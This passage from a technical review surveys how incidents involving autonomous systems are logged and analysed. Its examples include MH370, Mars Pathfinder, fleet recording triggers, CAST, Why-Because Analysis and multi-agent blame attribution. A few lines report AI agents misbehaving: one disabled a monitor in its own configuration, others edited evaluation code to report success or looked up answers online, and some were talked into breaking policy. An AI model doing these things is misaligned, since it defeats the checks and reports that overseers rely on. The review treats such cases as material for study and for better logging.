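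Older logs also helped the engineers correct two timing values that looked far too large. Both came from requests to log on to the network, including one in the final exchange, which the terminal seems to have started after losing power. The engineers found in the terminal's earlier records that such requests always carried an extra 4,600 microseconds. Without that correction, the calculated distance would have been wrong by about 690 kilometres.

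The aircraft needed no change because its terminal was already sending the replies and the ground station took the measurements. One upgrade in Perth therefore covered every aircraft that communicated through that station. The upgrade was not strictly an out-of-band logging update, because it improved an external recording and Inmarsat may have made it in a regular software release. But it served the same purpose, since a change made after one accident supplied evidence about another.

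Dickinson said that without the logged timing and frequency values, the search area could in theory have been 100 million square kilometres, compared with the 60,000 being searched in late 2014. By January 2017, searchers had scanned about 120,000 square kilometres of seabed without finding the main wreckage. A search in 2018 and another that ended in January 2026 also failed (AFP, 2026, *New hunt for flight MH370 ends with no clues to 12-year mystery*). Another search began on 6 December 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *Malaysia sets out timeline as MH370 search resumes*). The cause of the disappearance is still unknown.

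Inmarsat later shortened the wait before a connection check from an hour to 15 minutes. An airliner flying at 900 km/h covers only 225 kilometres in 15 minutes, so a similar search today would start with more closely spaced arcs.

### Mars Pathfinder: a fault reproduced on Earth

Engineers can sometimes find the cause of a problem without changing the logs. NASA's Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997, and a few days later its computer began to reset itself. Jones (1997) said in an early second-hand account, *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder*, that each reset lost data. Glenn Reeves, who led the spacecraft's software team, corrected this in *What really happened on Mars?* (1997), writing that the spacecraft kept the data it had already collected but put off the rest of the day's work until the next day.

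Eight times a second, one program on the spacecraft distributed new data and another checked that it had finished. If it had not, the computer reset. The designers had therefore anticipated the symptom, but they had missed this way of causing it:

1. A low-priority program for the weather instruments locked a shared list while using it.
2. Programs of medium priority interrupted it before it could release the lock.
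3. The high-priority program that distributed data needed the same list, so it had to wait for all of them.
4. The check found the distribution unfinished and reset the computer.

The flight software contained a tracing tool that could store detailed events in ring buffers. The programmers had set it to stop and output its data when this error occurred, but the output was too large to send to Earth. A later account, *Priority Inversion* (Reeves, 1999), says in one place that the debugging features were not enabled and in another that the tracer was enabled, so it is unclear whether the tracer was running on Mars.

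The team instead ran the same activities repeatedly on a copy of the system in the laboratory. The fault appeared in less than 18 hours, and the trace then made the cause obvious. The engineers changed the software so that a program holding the lock takes on the priority of any more important program waiting for it. They sent the spacecraft only the differences between the old and new software, which included no new logging, and a program on board validated and installed them.

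This worked because the team had the same software, a tracer and the list of activities the spacecraft had been carrying out. Even so, the engineers had seen the problem before landing and failed to reproduce it. An operator would find it harder to reproduce the delivery robot's encounter with the bicycle, because the operator could repeat the robot's route but not the cyclist's movements.

### Data-collection campaigns in vehicle fleets

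Carmakers send new recording rules to vehicles on the road, mostly to collect examples for training their driving software. At Tesla in 2021, cars ran 221 hand-written triggers that looked for useful scenes, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed. Another newsletter, codecompass00, in *How Tesla Continuously and Automatically Improves Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, describes how such a trigger can be a small trained program. A campaign goes roughly like this:

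1. Engineers notice that the driving software struggles with something, such as a transparent truck.
2. They gather a small set of pictures of it and train a small program to recognise similar scenes.
3. They send this program to the cars. It reuses the image analysis that the driving software already performs, so it adds little work.
4. When it finds a match, the car saves a short clip and sends it back.
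5. The engineers examine the clips, adjust the trigger and send out the new version.

NVIDIA, which supplied the chips for Tesla's training computer, reported that the resulting collection held roughly a million ten-second clips and took up 1.5 petabytes, or about 1.5 gigabytes per clip.

Rivian, an American electric vehicle maker, described a similar system in December 2025. According to Fortune (2025), its chief executive said that the fleet has a "data policy" for identifying "important and interesting events". Quartr's *Rivian Automotive (RIVN) AI and Autonomy Day summary* says that real-world triggers activate the device, called an Autonomy Data Recorder. According to Rivian, the vehicles send tagged clips to the company's servers, which sort and label them automatically.

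These accounts come from the companies or rely on their presentations. They give the number of triggers or clips but not the share of relevant events that the triggers catch, the figure an investigator would most want to know.

Refining a trigger also corrects unwanted recordings much more easily than missed events. Suppose the operator of 3,000 delivery robots sends them a rule to save a 30-second clip whenever a bicycle is within half a metre. On the first day it receives 2,000 clips, or 3 terabytes, and 1,900 of them show parked bicycles. It adds a condition that the bicycle must be moving, and the next day it receives about 100 clips.

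If the software mistakes some cyclists for pedestrians, a rule that saves clips of cyclists will not trigger for them, and the operator will receive no clips showing the error. To find these cases, the operator needs records that do not depend on the rule, such as complaints, street camera footage or a random sample of clips.

### Waiting for the event to happen again

A logging update normally can't recover missing data about the event that prompted it. Inmarsat's upgrade could not add timing values to the records of Air France 447, and dynamic instrumentation has the same limit. Data still in memory are an exception. If a complaint arrives before the robot's buffer overwrites them, the operator can command the robot to save them.

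Otherwise the operator has to wait for a similar event. The average wait is easy to calculate:

average wait in days = operating hours per event ÷ (number of vehicles × hours each works per day)

For an event that occurs once in 100,000 operating hours, with each robot working ten hours a day, the waits are as follows.

| Robots with the new rule | Average wait | Time for a 95% chance of at least one event |
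|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 years | 82 years |
| 30 | 11 months | 2.7 years |
| 3,000 | 3.3 days | 10 days |

The last column assumes that events happen independently and at a steady rate. The whole table also assumes that the rule catches every event. If it catches only half of them, all the waits double.

Logging updates are therefore much more useful to large fleets than to small ones, but even a large fleet can go a long time without encountering a very rare event. If a kind of event occurs once in 100 million hours, 3,000 robots will take nine years on average to encounter it, by which time the operator may have replaced them. When there are many such kinds, as the heavy-tail argument suggests, writing a separate narrow rule for each would rarely be worth the effort.

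A rule that also covers near misses would record useful clips sooner. If 50 bicycles pass within half a metre of a robot for every one that a robot touches, a close pass occurs once in 2,000 hours of operation. With all 3,000 robots working, they would record one about every 40 minutes. Those clips could show whether the robots tend to swerve towards cyclists, but not what happens when a side panel catches a bag.

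Waiting also puts people at risk, since the next contact may break another wrist. The operator could reduce that risk by making the robots slow down near bicycles while it collects data, but this would change the behaviour it wants to study.

### Deriving new monitors from the safety argument

Besides complaints and accidents, ideas for new logging can come from the safety case, which is the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) describes a method in which engineers ask what could happen in service to undermine each claim in the safety case. They then decide what to monitor, how to judge it and what result should trigger a review. The paper's examples concern a self-driving vehicle.

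| Claim | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle detects objects well enough | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet | Rate exceeds the test results by 10% |
| The tests covered the conditions of use | Features of camera images, such as light levels | Images fall outside the range used in testing |
| Engineers developed the object detection software soundly | The software version the vehicle is running | The version is not an approved one |

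When a trigger fires, the responsible organisation works out which claims are in doubt. It may find a good reason to keep those claims, or it may have to limit where the vehicles go, slow them down or withdraw the fleet.

Asking what would undermine each claim about a system gives a logging team a reason for each item on its list and helps it notice claims that nobody is checking. For example, a delivery robot operator might claim that its robots detect every collision. A complaint about a contact that the robot did not log would undermine that claim, so the operator can monitor for such complaints. One would be enough to trigger a review.

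The engineers still have to foresee how a claim could fail, so the result is another list of anticipated events. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy expect regular reviews to add monitors after deployment. Some monitors are also hard to build. For example, a vehicle can't count the pedestrians it misses unless a second sensor or a person reviewing the images finds them. The paper demonstrates the method on a simplified example and leaves testing its effectiveness in service to later work.

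### Choosing which vehicles to collect from

The Safety Critical Systems Club asks in objective PLT1-6 for enough monitoring in operation to identify new hazards and help deal with them. The Club accepts that a company may be unable to analyse every input from a large fleet, but expects a reasoned argument for what the company does analyse. It suggests choosing vehicles at random in some cases and, in others, favouring those that have encountered more unusual conditions.

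Giving a logging rule to more of the robots in unusual conditions finds strange events sooner but distorts the totals. Suppose every robot in a snowy city uses the bicycle rule, but only one robot in ten does elsewhere. The operator receives 40 clips from the snowy city and 20 from everywhere else, so two thirds of the clips come from the snowy city. If the robots elsewhere were chosen at random, their 20 clips represent about 200 events, and the snowy city's true share is about 40 out of 240, or one sixth. The operator can make this correction only if it recorded which robots had the rule.

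While an update to the logging rules is spreading, the operator needs to know which robots have it. Suppose the new rules save a clip whenever a bicycle passes close to a robot. If 1,000 robots have the update and send a total of ten clips a week, and later 3,000 have it and send a total of 30, close passes have not become more common. A robot that sends no clips may have met no bicycles or may still be running the old rules. Each saved file should therefore include the version of the rules that produced it, and the operator should calculate rates using only the hours that robots worked with that version.

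### Installing an update safely

Like the tracing tools tested on servers, a new logging rule can delay a robot's controllers even if it adds little work on average. If the bicycle rule takes 2 milliseconds per camera frame at 20 frames a second, it uses 4% of one processor core, but it can take up a fifth of a 10-millisecond control cycle. Operators can reduce this risk by giving logging a lower priority and a fixed time limit. They can also have the robot record when it skips a measurement.

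The Club has two objectives for changes made after deployment. It wrote them mainly for changes to machine-learning components, such as new neural network weights, but the reasoning behind them also applies to changes to logging.

Objective ARC3-1 requires that inappropriate or unauthorised changes do not occur. A change can be inappropriate if it interferes with other parts of the system, as the slow bicycle rule would. The guidance suggests defining a set of situations in which the system must meet a minimum level of performance before a change is installed. It says that protecting performance in rare situations is harder.

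An unauthorised change could come from an attacker, a rogue employee, or the system's own developers if they skip the required checks. Skipped checks are a particular concern for out-of-band updates, because a company under pressure after an accident will be tempted to send one quickly. Cryptographic signatures would let a robot reject updates from outsiders, but it would still accept a rushed update that the company had signed.

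Objective ARC3-2 requires appropriate behaviour before, during and after a change. For a car, the guidance suggests waiting until it is parked with the engine off and nobody inside, or until it reaches a designated place such as the owner's garage. The developer also has to prevent a vehicle from going too long without a suitable opportunity to install the change. If installation fails, the vehicle can usually return to its "last known good" configuration. If the change was meant to fill a gap in the logs, reverting brings the gap back, so the operator needs to know that the vehicle has reverted.

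Updates can remove logging as well as add it. An operator could switch off a trigger that records embarrassing events, and an AI agent with access to its own configuration could disable a monitor, as one of OpenAI's agents did. A history of every change to the logging rules, stored where neither the operator nor the agent can alter it, would at least show when a trigger was removed.

New rules can also collect information that people near the system did not expect it to keep. The bicycle rule would send the operator video of cyclists who only passed close to a robot. The operator could blur faces, start by collecting distances and speeds, and request video only for the closest passes. It could also give each rule an end date. After ten days with 3,000 robots, the operator would probably have recorded at least one contact if contacts still occur once in 100,000 hours, and it could then decide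 whether it needs more data.

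## Methods for working from records to causes, and how well they perform

Post-incident analysis uses records and testimony to work out what happened and why. To explain a fall, for example, an investigator might have to connect a video of a robot beside a bicycle with a log of the robot's motor currents.

### Building a timeline

Investigators must first keep the records from changing. They copy the data before anyone restarts the machine, work only on the copy, and store a digital fingerprint of the original. They also need the software version, settings, maps and logging rules the machine was using, because its operator may replace them all within days. For an AI agent, the equivalents are the model version, the agent's instructions and the tools it could use.

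Next, investigators convert every record to one clock, for example by finding moments that appear in both a log and a video, and put the events in order. *Root Cause Analysis* (Ladkin, 2012) describes a time-actor matrix, which comes from a method that investigators developed over decades of investigating aircraft accidents. Each person or machine has a row, and time runs from left to right. Investigators mark where they lack information, propose events that could fill each gap, and list the data that would confirm them. In the delivery robot's case, the cyclist's row would be empty until the fall, which is a reason to look for cameras along the path.

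Automated tools need a fault's start time to within a few seconds. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) studied driverless haulage trucks from Volvo Autonomous Solutions in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*. People in the field often write the ticket reporting a fault after a truck has stopped, so the time on it can be several minutes late. The researchers' software therefore searches the truck's log for the last moment of normal operation and the first error, and builds the timeline around them. The delivery robot logged no error, so its investigators would have to get the time from the shop's camera.

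### Rival explanations

An investigator who settles on one explanation early may read every later record as support for it. Seegers and colleagues cite an analysis of 48,000 simulated diagnostic runs in which AI agents that had formed an early theory also rarely gave it up, even when later evidence contradicted it. One safeguard is to write down several explanations and work out where their predictions differ.

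| Why did the cyclist fall? | Shop's video should show | Robot's motor readings should show |
|---|---|---|
| The robot touched the bag | Panel and bag meeting | Perhaps a brief disturbance |
| The cyclist swerved to avoid the robot | A gap, and the bicycle turning away | Nothing unusual |
| The cyclist slipped on the wet path | A gap, and the bicycle going straight on | Nothing unusual |

The motor readings might support the first explanation, but they cannot distinguish between the other two. Investigators who know this will ask for the video before the shop's system overwrites it.

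Kepner-Tregoe analysis, an established technique, compares when and where a problem occurred with times and places where it could have occurred but didn't. For example, if a robot touched a bicycle near a puddle but passed 40 bicycles on dry ground that week without touching any, the puddle would stand out as a difference.

### Why-Because Analysis

Why-Because Analysis, which Peter Ladkin's group at Bielefeld University teaches and develops, connects facts into a graph of causes. Analysts use it mainly for rail and airline accidents. Sanders, in *Why-Because Analysis*, gives the two questions on which it rests:

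- **Counterfactual Test:** if the possible cause had not occurred, could the effect still have occurred? If the answer is no, the cause is a "necessary causal factor".
- **Causal Sufficiency Test:** if all the listed causes are present, does the effect necessarily occur? If the answer is no, at least one cause is missing.

In the first test, analysts imagine a world as similar as possible to the real one but without the possible cause. Here is an invented log of the cyclist's fall, including what the investigators learned from sources outside the robot.

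| Entry | Time | Source | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17:30:01 | Robot | Puddle detected ahead |
| 2 | 17:30:02 | Robot | List of nearby objects is empty |
| 3 | 17:30:03 | Robot | Robot steers around the puddle |
| 4 | 17:30:05 | Shop's camera (nothing in the robot's log) | Side panel touches a bicycle's bag |
| 5 | 17:30:06 | Robot | Software reports "no collision" |
| 6 | Seconds later | Cyclist | Cyclist falls, outside the camera's view |

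A flowchart from Bielefeld University tells analysts to remove presumptions before they list the facts. Entry 5 is a fact about what the software reported. That no collision happened is a presumption, and entry 4 contradicts it. The analysis then works backwards from the fall:

1. Without the touch, the cyclist would probably have stayed upright, so entry 4 is a cause of entry 6.
2. If the robot had gone straight on, the panel would not have reached the bag, so entry 3 is a cause of entry 4.
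3. Without the puddle the robot would not have steered, and with a bicycle on its object list it would have waited. Entries 1 and 2 are both causes of entry 3.
4. If the software had reported a collision at 17:30:06, the cyclist would still have fallen. Entry 5 is not a cause of the fall.
5. The analysts now apply the sufficiency test. Steering around a puddle does not always lead to a touch. The bicycle also had to be within reach, which the video shows, so they add that fact.
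6. A touch on a bag does not always bring a cyclist down either. The analysts suspect that the path was slippery, but they have no record of it. Ladkin allows them to add it as long as they clearly label it as an assumption.

| Effect | Causes in the finished graph |
|---|---|
| Cyclist falls | Panel touches bag; path is slippery (assumption) |
| Panel touches bag | Robot steers around the puddle; bicycle is within reach |
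| Robot steers around the puddle | Puddle ahead; object list is empty; software avoids puddles when nothing is nearby |
| Object list is empty | Unknown, because the buffer overwrote the side camera's images |

Without the shop's video, only the cyclist's account would connect the robot to the fall. The analysts could still include the touch as an assumption, but every cause on the robot's side of the graph would depend on that assumption.

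The graph also omits the side panel's lack of a contact sensor, because a sensor would not have prevented the fall. The missing sensor is the most useful finding in the case for anyone redesigning the log. To include it, the analysts would have to start a second graph from a different event, such as the robot driving on without a record of the contact.

According to Ladkin, graphs of airline accidents typically have 30 to 120 facts, and a beginner with the right software can produce a passable first analysis within two hours. But beginners find it hard to pick out the facts from a narrative, and the method gives limited guidance on what to fix. In *Checking and Comparison of WB-Graphs*, Ladkin (2005) also notes the claim that the method is objective, meaning that different groups will reach more or less the same causal conclusions apart from differences in how they interpret the facts. Ladkin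 proposes ways to simplify graphs so that researchers can compare them, which they must do to test the claim.

### Replay and counterfactual simulation

The analysts answered each "what if" above by judgement. For some of these questions, a computer can run the experiment.

Replaying the robot's recorded inputs could have helped explain the empty object list if the side camera's images had survived. If the replay had also produced an empty list, the investigators would have known that the software had failed to recognise the bicycle. If the list had included the bicycle, they would have looked for something the replay did not reproduce, such as an overloaded processor.

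Replaying a language model exactly takes some care, because a server that handles several requests together can round numbers differently. *AUDITA*, the 2026 proposal for auditing groups of AI agents, therefore runs replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server. For models on another company's servers, it repeats the replay and reports a statistical result.

To find out what would have happened if the robot had acted differently, investigators need counterfactual simulation, which reruns the event with one thing changed:

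1. They rebuild the scene from the timeline, with the path, the puddle, the robot and the bicycle.
2. They run it unchanged. If the simulated panel misses the bag, something in the model is wrong.
3. They change one thing, such as starting the turn a second later.
4. They repeat both runs many times with slightly different speeds and positions, within the errors of the measurements, and count how often the touch still occurs.

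The tool ROCAS automates part of this for self-driving cars. According to Seegers and colleagues, it repeatedly reruns a scenario with different software and physical settings to narrow down the cause. A simulator must be able to reproduce the scenario, and a single field recording may not be enough for that.

The simulation's result can mislead if other people would have reacted to the robot's changed behaviour. A bicycle at 15 km/h gains 2.5 metres a second on a robot at 6 km/h, so in the simulation, delaying the robot's turn by one second lets the cyclist get clear. The real cyclist might have braked on seeing the robot head straight for a puddle, and could then have been beside it when it turned.

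The simulator may also be wrong about the physics. If it places the robot and the bicycle only to within 10 centimetres, it cannot distinguish a touch from a 5-centimetre gap. Running the scene unchanged reveals some errors, but others can cancel out. If the simulated robot turns too sharply and the simulated bicycle rides too far away, the two could still touch at the right moment. Those errors would no longer cancel out once the investigators changed the turn.

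A third problem affects both the Counterfactual Test and simulation. Two AI agents might each order a robot arm to start while a technician is reaching into its cage, when either order is enough to start it. If investigators remove either order, the arm still starts, so by this test neither agent caused the injury. Andreas and Guenther (2022) describe the usual solution in philosophy, which is to test one cause while supposing that the other is absent. Investigators can do the same if they have noticed the second order.

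### Organisational causes and CAST

A graph that ends at an empty object list will not lead investigators to the decision to put the robot's only contact sensor in its front bumper. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an accident model based on systems theory that is meant to go beyond assigning blame and include social and organisational factors. Causal Analysis using Systems Theory (CAST) is the method of analysis based on that model. Investigators using CAST treat an accident as a failure of control. Operators, managers, regulators and software each control part of a system, and the investigators try to find out why their combined control did not keep it safe.

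MIT-(IC)3's *Cyber Safety* (2015) applies CAST to unauthorised access to customers' payment card data at the retailer TJX, in nine steps:

1. Define the system and the hazard.
2. State the safety requirements for the whole system.
3. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part and what information comes back.
4. List the events just before the loss.
5. Analyse the physical system.
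6. Move up through the levels of control.
7. Examine coordination and communication.
8. Examine how the system changed over time.
9. Make recommendations.

For each controller, analysts record its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the flaws in its picture of the situation, and the context. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* works through the 2006 crash of Comair flight 5191 in Lexington, Kentucky, which took off from a runway that was too short for it. This is a small part of the analysis:

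| Controller | Unsafe action | Mistaken belief | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight crew | Taxied to runway 26 instead of 22 | They were on runway 22 | Darkness, tiredness, and an airport diagram that did not match the taxi route |
| Air traffic controller | Cleared the take-off while the aircraft was at the wrong runway | The aircraft had reached runway 22 | Tired, and handling both tower and radar alone |
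| Airport authority | Changed a taxiway and announced it only with minimal signs | Airport users would speak up if they were confused | The last three federal inspections had found full compliance |
| Air traffic management | Gave the two-controller staffing rule only verbally | The rule was clear | Tight budgets |

The analysis lists no failures in the aircraft. Even a complete cockpit recording would not have included the staffing rule or the airport's inspections. Investigators need documents and interviews for those, and CAST helps them decide whom to ask.

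The course material also warns against hindsight bias. It tells analysts to assume that people acted reasonably given the pressures and uncertainty they faced, and to ask why their actions made sense at the time.

CAST can treat the delivery robot's software as one of the controllers. The software's picture of the situation was wrong because its object list was empty. The next level up is the operator, whose managers may have believed that the robots detect every collision. An analyst would ask what information could have corrected that belief, and whether complaints from the public ever reached the engineers. These questions lead the analyst to the missing sensor, which the graph of the fall left out.

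However, the nine steps include no test of whether each factor made a difference. The Comair analysis lists the airline's bankruptcy as part of the context because money worries stressed pilots and were a frequent topic of conversation. Investigators cannot repeat the events of that morning with a solvent airline to check whether the crew would have used the right runway.

In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied CAST and seven other methods to Uber's fatal crash in Tempe. Only CAST and AcciMap, which arranges causes in layers from equipment up to government, covered every level of the system. They recommended AcciMap for road collisions because it did best on their other criteria. But they scored the practical criteria themselves and took others from Jens Rasmussen, whose work also produced AcciMap. They acknowledge that AcciMap's good result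 on Rasmussen's criteria is perhaps unsurprising. The comparison measured coverage and convenience, not whether analysts using a method reach the right causes.

Applications to AI are recent. *CAST for AI Systems* (2025), a presentation from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, describes research that applies systems theory to AI incidents and the losses they cause.

### Automated analysis of driverless trucks

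All these methods take people's time, and researchers have begun to give parts of the work to language models. For the haulage trucks, Seegers and colleagues built a system of several AI analysts:

1. One program rewrites the ticket so that it describes only the symptoms, and stores any theory about the cause separately.
2. Conventional software picks out the relevant data from several gigabytes of recordings, and a language model condenses them into a timeline.
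3. Four AI analysts study the timeline independently, each with different techniques. One builds a tree of the conditions that could have led to the failure, for example, and another traces messages through the program code.
4. If the ticket contained a theory, a fifth analyst looks for evidence for and against it. The other four never see it.
5. The system merges matching explanations and ranks them. An explanation ranks higher if several analysts reached it separately.

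The researchers tested the system on 12 past incidents that engineers had already solved, using the program code as it stood before each fix. They compared it with a single AI agent that had the same model and tools. The table shows the number of incidents in which each pointed to code that the engineers later changed.

| Correct location | Several analysts: first explanation | Several analysts: top three | Single agent: first explanation | Single agent: top three |
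|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module | 9 | 11 | 6 | 9 |
| File | 8 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Function | 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The median cost per incident was $8.69 with several analysts and $0.94 with one. The researchers acknowledge that with only 12 incidents, a difference of two could be due to chance.

Two of the company's engineers also judged the explanations against the known fixes. One accepted at least one of the top three explanations in nine incidents, and the other did so in four. In three incidents, the system named a file or module that the engineers had changed, but neither engineer accepted its explanation. A correct location can shorten the search, but someone still has to work out the cause.

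An unexpected cause can be missed or ranked too low, as one incident shows. A truck on a ramp stopped at an edge marked as a forbidden drop-off, and in some repeat runs it drove onto the edge. The person who reported it had seen the truck briefly exceed its speed limit and blamed the speed control. The actual cause was that the software searched for undrivable ground only below a certain speed, so the brief excess switched the search off and the software did not detect the edge. The single agent followed the reporter's theory in all three of its explanations. One of the separate analysts found the real cause, but the system ranked it third because no other analyst had found it.

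Ranking explanations by agreement among analysts works well when the cause is easy to recognise. An unanticipated cause may occur to only one analyst, so engineers should read the whole list. They should also keep the reporter's theory. In another incident, only the analyst that examined the reporter's theory found an explanation that both engineers gave the top rating.

### Dividing responsibility among agents

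When several AI agents work together, investigators also want to know which of them caused a failure. *AUDITA* starts from signed messages between the agents and discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest change to the remaining messages that would have prevented the harm, and checks the answer by replay:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (number of messages changed + number of messages held fixed)

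For the two agents that started the robot arm, preventing the injury requires removing both orders, with nothing held fixed, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1 ÷ 2, or one half. A missing message, such as a halt order that a supervisor should have sent, can also count as a cause. Finally, *AUDITA* checks whether each agent broke a duty registered beforehand, and finds an agent culpable only if it broke such a duty and contributed to the harm.

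The researchers tested this on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems, with some faults inserted on purpose, and on simulated robot accidents based on patterns in 42 public accident records. The scores measure the distance between the reported and the correct responsibility, so lower scores are better.

| Method | Mathematics problems | Simulated accidents |
|---|---|---|
| *AUDITA* | 0.170 | 0.000 |
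| Language model reads the whole log and names a culprit | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Removing one message at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |

The perfect score is limited evidence of accuracy because the correct answers follow the same definition of responsibility that *AUDITA* uses. The results on 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault are more informative. *AUDITA* assigned no blame in any of them, while the language model named a culprit every time, although its instructions offered "none" as an answer.

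The verdicts also depend on the registered duties. When the researchers changed only the duties, culpability changed in about 70% of cases. If an agent causes harm in a way that no registered duty forbids, *AUDITA* can report that the agent was involved but not that it was culpable.

The advantage disappears without replay. The Who and When benchmark (2025) contains 184 logs of failed tasks, each labeled with the agent and step that caused the failure. Nobody can rerun these tasks, so a tool has to work from the text alone. The best published methods found the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. *AUDITA* reports a 2026 repeat of the test in which a language model reached 51.1% for agents and up to 33.7% for steps, depending on how it read the log. A version of *AUDITA* that only reads the text scored 40.8% and 32.1%. The repeat used Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, so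 current models may do considerably better.

The labels may be incomplete. In 58.7% of the logs, an agent responsible for checking or directing the work stayed silent through the decisive error, yet the label names a different agent as the one at fault. A tool that named both would give a fuller account, but the benchmark accepts only one.

### Errors found by reading agents' logs

Reading logs can also reveal errors in the test. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark in which agents act as customer service staff for an airline. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse. Language models then read the logs and judged whether the agents' answers should have counted as correct, and the researchers checked each task by hand.

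Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the share of tasks that an agent could complete five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 agents. The search began with tasks that agents failed, so it was less likely to find flaws that made scores too high.

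The logs also showed differences that the scores had hidden. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but simulated customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy. From other evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues collected further problems that came to light through logs:

- Agents looked up the answers online or found them in later versions of the program they were supposed to repair.
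- Agents changed the evaluation's own code so that it reported success.
- A scoring bug lowered one model's result by 16%.
- Agents charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount.

They argue that better benchmark design cannot replace this work, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find.

### Testing for causes nobody expected

Testers need a correct answer to score a tool, so most of these tests use known causes. The mathematics problems contained inserted faults, and the simulated accidents had planned causes. The truck incidents are more realistic because they happened during testing and operation, and engineers had to work out what went wrong. But the researchers chose only incidents that engineers had solved, that led to a code change, and that had a surviving recording. These criteria exclude any incident the company still cannot explain,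 and any like the incident with the cyclist, where the machine's own log is missing the decisive moment.

Kirgis and colleagues came closest to searching for unknown errors, because they had no answer key showing which tasks were flawed. Without a key, they also could not say how many flaws they had missed. They later learned that another group had found many of the same problems. As with the school bus violations, researchers could compare the two lists to estimate how many flaws both groups missed.

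A company could test a tool on unexpected causes by running it on each new incident before the engineers know the cause, and storing its explanation until they do. This would take months, but it would include causes nobody had listed. A quicker test would be to delete the decisive entry from the log of a solved incident. A good tool should then report that the evidence is insufficient. The language model that named a culprit in 300 blameless accidents would probably name one here too.

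## What investigators and developers say they need, and what rules require

Another way to decide what to log is to ask the people who will use the records. Few researchers have surveyed or interviewed them about this, so most of the evidence is expert proposals.

### Investigators of road accidents

Arnold and Perren (2022), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, propose how Britain could investigate incidents involving automated vehicles. They wrote the report for the Department for Transport while at TRL, a transport research company whose consultants also reconstruct collisions for court cases. They describe current police practice, compare it with air, rail and marine investigation, and draw up an investigation process for slow vehicles with no operator on board. They based their list of what investigators need on professional judgement, as they did not survey any.

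They call the data for a reconstruction "difficult to specify" because it depends on the collision, although speeds, distances and times are nearly always useful. For an automated vehicle, they also want:

- the objects the system detected, with their calculated positions and paths, to compare with street cameras and witnesses;
- the software version, because a later update may already have fixed the fault;
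- whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for;
- data from 30 seconds before the incident to 30 seconds after it, in a standard format and protected against alteration.

Measures of how close a near miss came to a collision would also help. One is post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. But Arnold and Perren note that a vehicle may not capture such measures if the incident happened because it failed to recognise the danger.

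Arnold and Perren's list of seven event types has the same difficulty. It includes a "proximity conflict", in which a vehicle comes extremely close to something and nobody takes avoiding action, apparently because somebody was unaware. If the delivery robot had narrowly missed the cyclist's bag, that would have been a proximity conflict, and the cyclist or a bystander would have had to report it. Arnold and Perren do want a system for public reports, which the police would see first in case someone is in danger or a human driver has committed an offence.

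Investigators also have trouble finding out what data exist. Police can ask a manufacturer for data, but they often don't know what a particular vehicle stores, so they never ask. Arnold and Perren estimated in 2022 that investigators could retrieve data from event data recorders in only 15–20% of vehicles on British roads, even though these recorders are well known.

Their main remedy is an independent body with legal powers to collect evidence. It would investigate causes, leaving the police to investigate offences and a regulator to check whether the company had kept to the terms of its approval. A single body could build expertise that 43 separate police forces would struggle to acquire. It would also publish its lessons, so that every company could learn from a rare situation the first time any vehicle encountered it.

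### An invented failure in healthcare

Carl Macrae, who led the investigations of the staged robot accidents, studied what a health service needs in order to learn from failures of autonomous systems. The project ran from 2023 to 2024 with the Care Quality Commission, England's regulator of health and social care. Nottingham University Business School's *Autonomous incidents* lists the expected difficulties: opaque technology, unforeseen failures, the range of expertise an investigation needs, and the number of bodies that share responsibility.

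The University of York's *Autonomous incidents* describes a method in four stages:

1. The team invents a major failure, such as a system that misses diagnoses in the scans of many patients, and maps the factors that could contribute to it.
2. It identifies smaller incidents that could have given warning, and the data that developers, hospitals, regulators and investigators would each need.
3. The participants simulate the response from the first report to the end of the investigation.
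4. The team defines the roles and procedures that a real health service would need.

A missed diagnosis is a good test case because the system's log may show a normal scan and a normal result. Nobody may notice the mistake until the patient falls ill, perhaps years later, and somebody re-examines the image. The hospital would then need the image, the result and the software version, but a typical ring buffer would have overwritten them long before.

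The results in the York summary are early. The team had explored types of incident and their possible precursors, narrowed its focus to medical imaging, and was still developing the scenario with regulators and clinicians. Discussing a concrete case should draw more specific answers from each group than a general question about data needs. But because the participants choose the failure, they are likely to ask for records that would explain that particular failure.

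### Developers

*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports an anonymous survey of people who had built autonomous systems or used model-based software engineering, in which developers design software as formal models. Respondents answered between April and June 2019. Only 12% of the autonomous components they described used machine learning, while 35% used explicit rules, so the survey is a poor guide to current AI agents.

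Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues recruited respondents through their own contacts, mailing lists, conferences and emails to more than 300 people who had published papers on autonomy. Of the 129 people who started the survey, 110 had relevant experience. Space accounted for 40% of respondents and the car industry for only 9%, which the researchers think may be due to confidentiality rules. Many people skipped questions. For example, only 34 stated their role in the project, so each of them accounts for about 3 percentage points of the results for that question.

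The survey asked how teams monitored autonomous components while they were running. Monitoring doesn't require logging, since a program can check each speed reading against a permitted range without storing it. None of the six sections was about the records people would want after an accident, even though 45% of respondents worked on systems whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The researchers are now repeating the survey.

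### Records for AI agents

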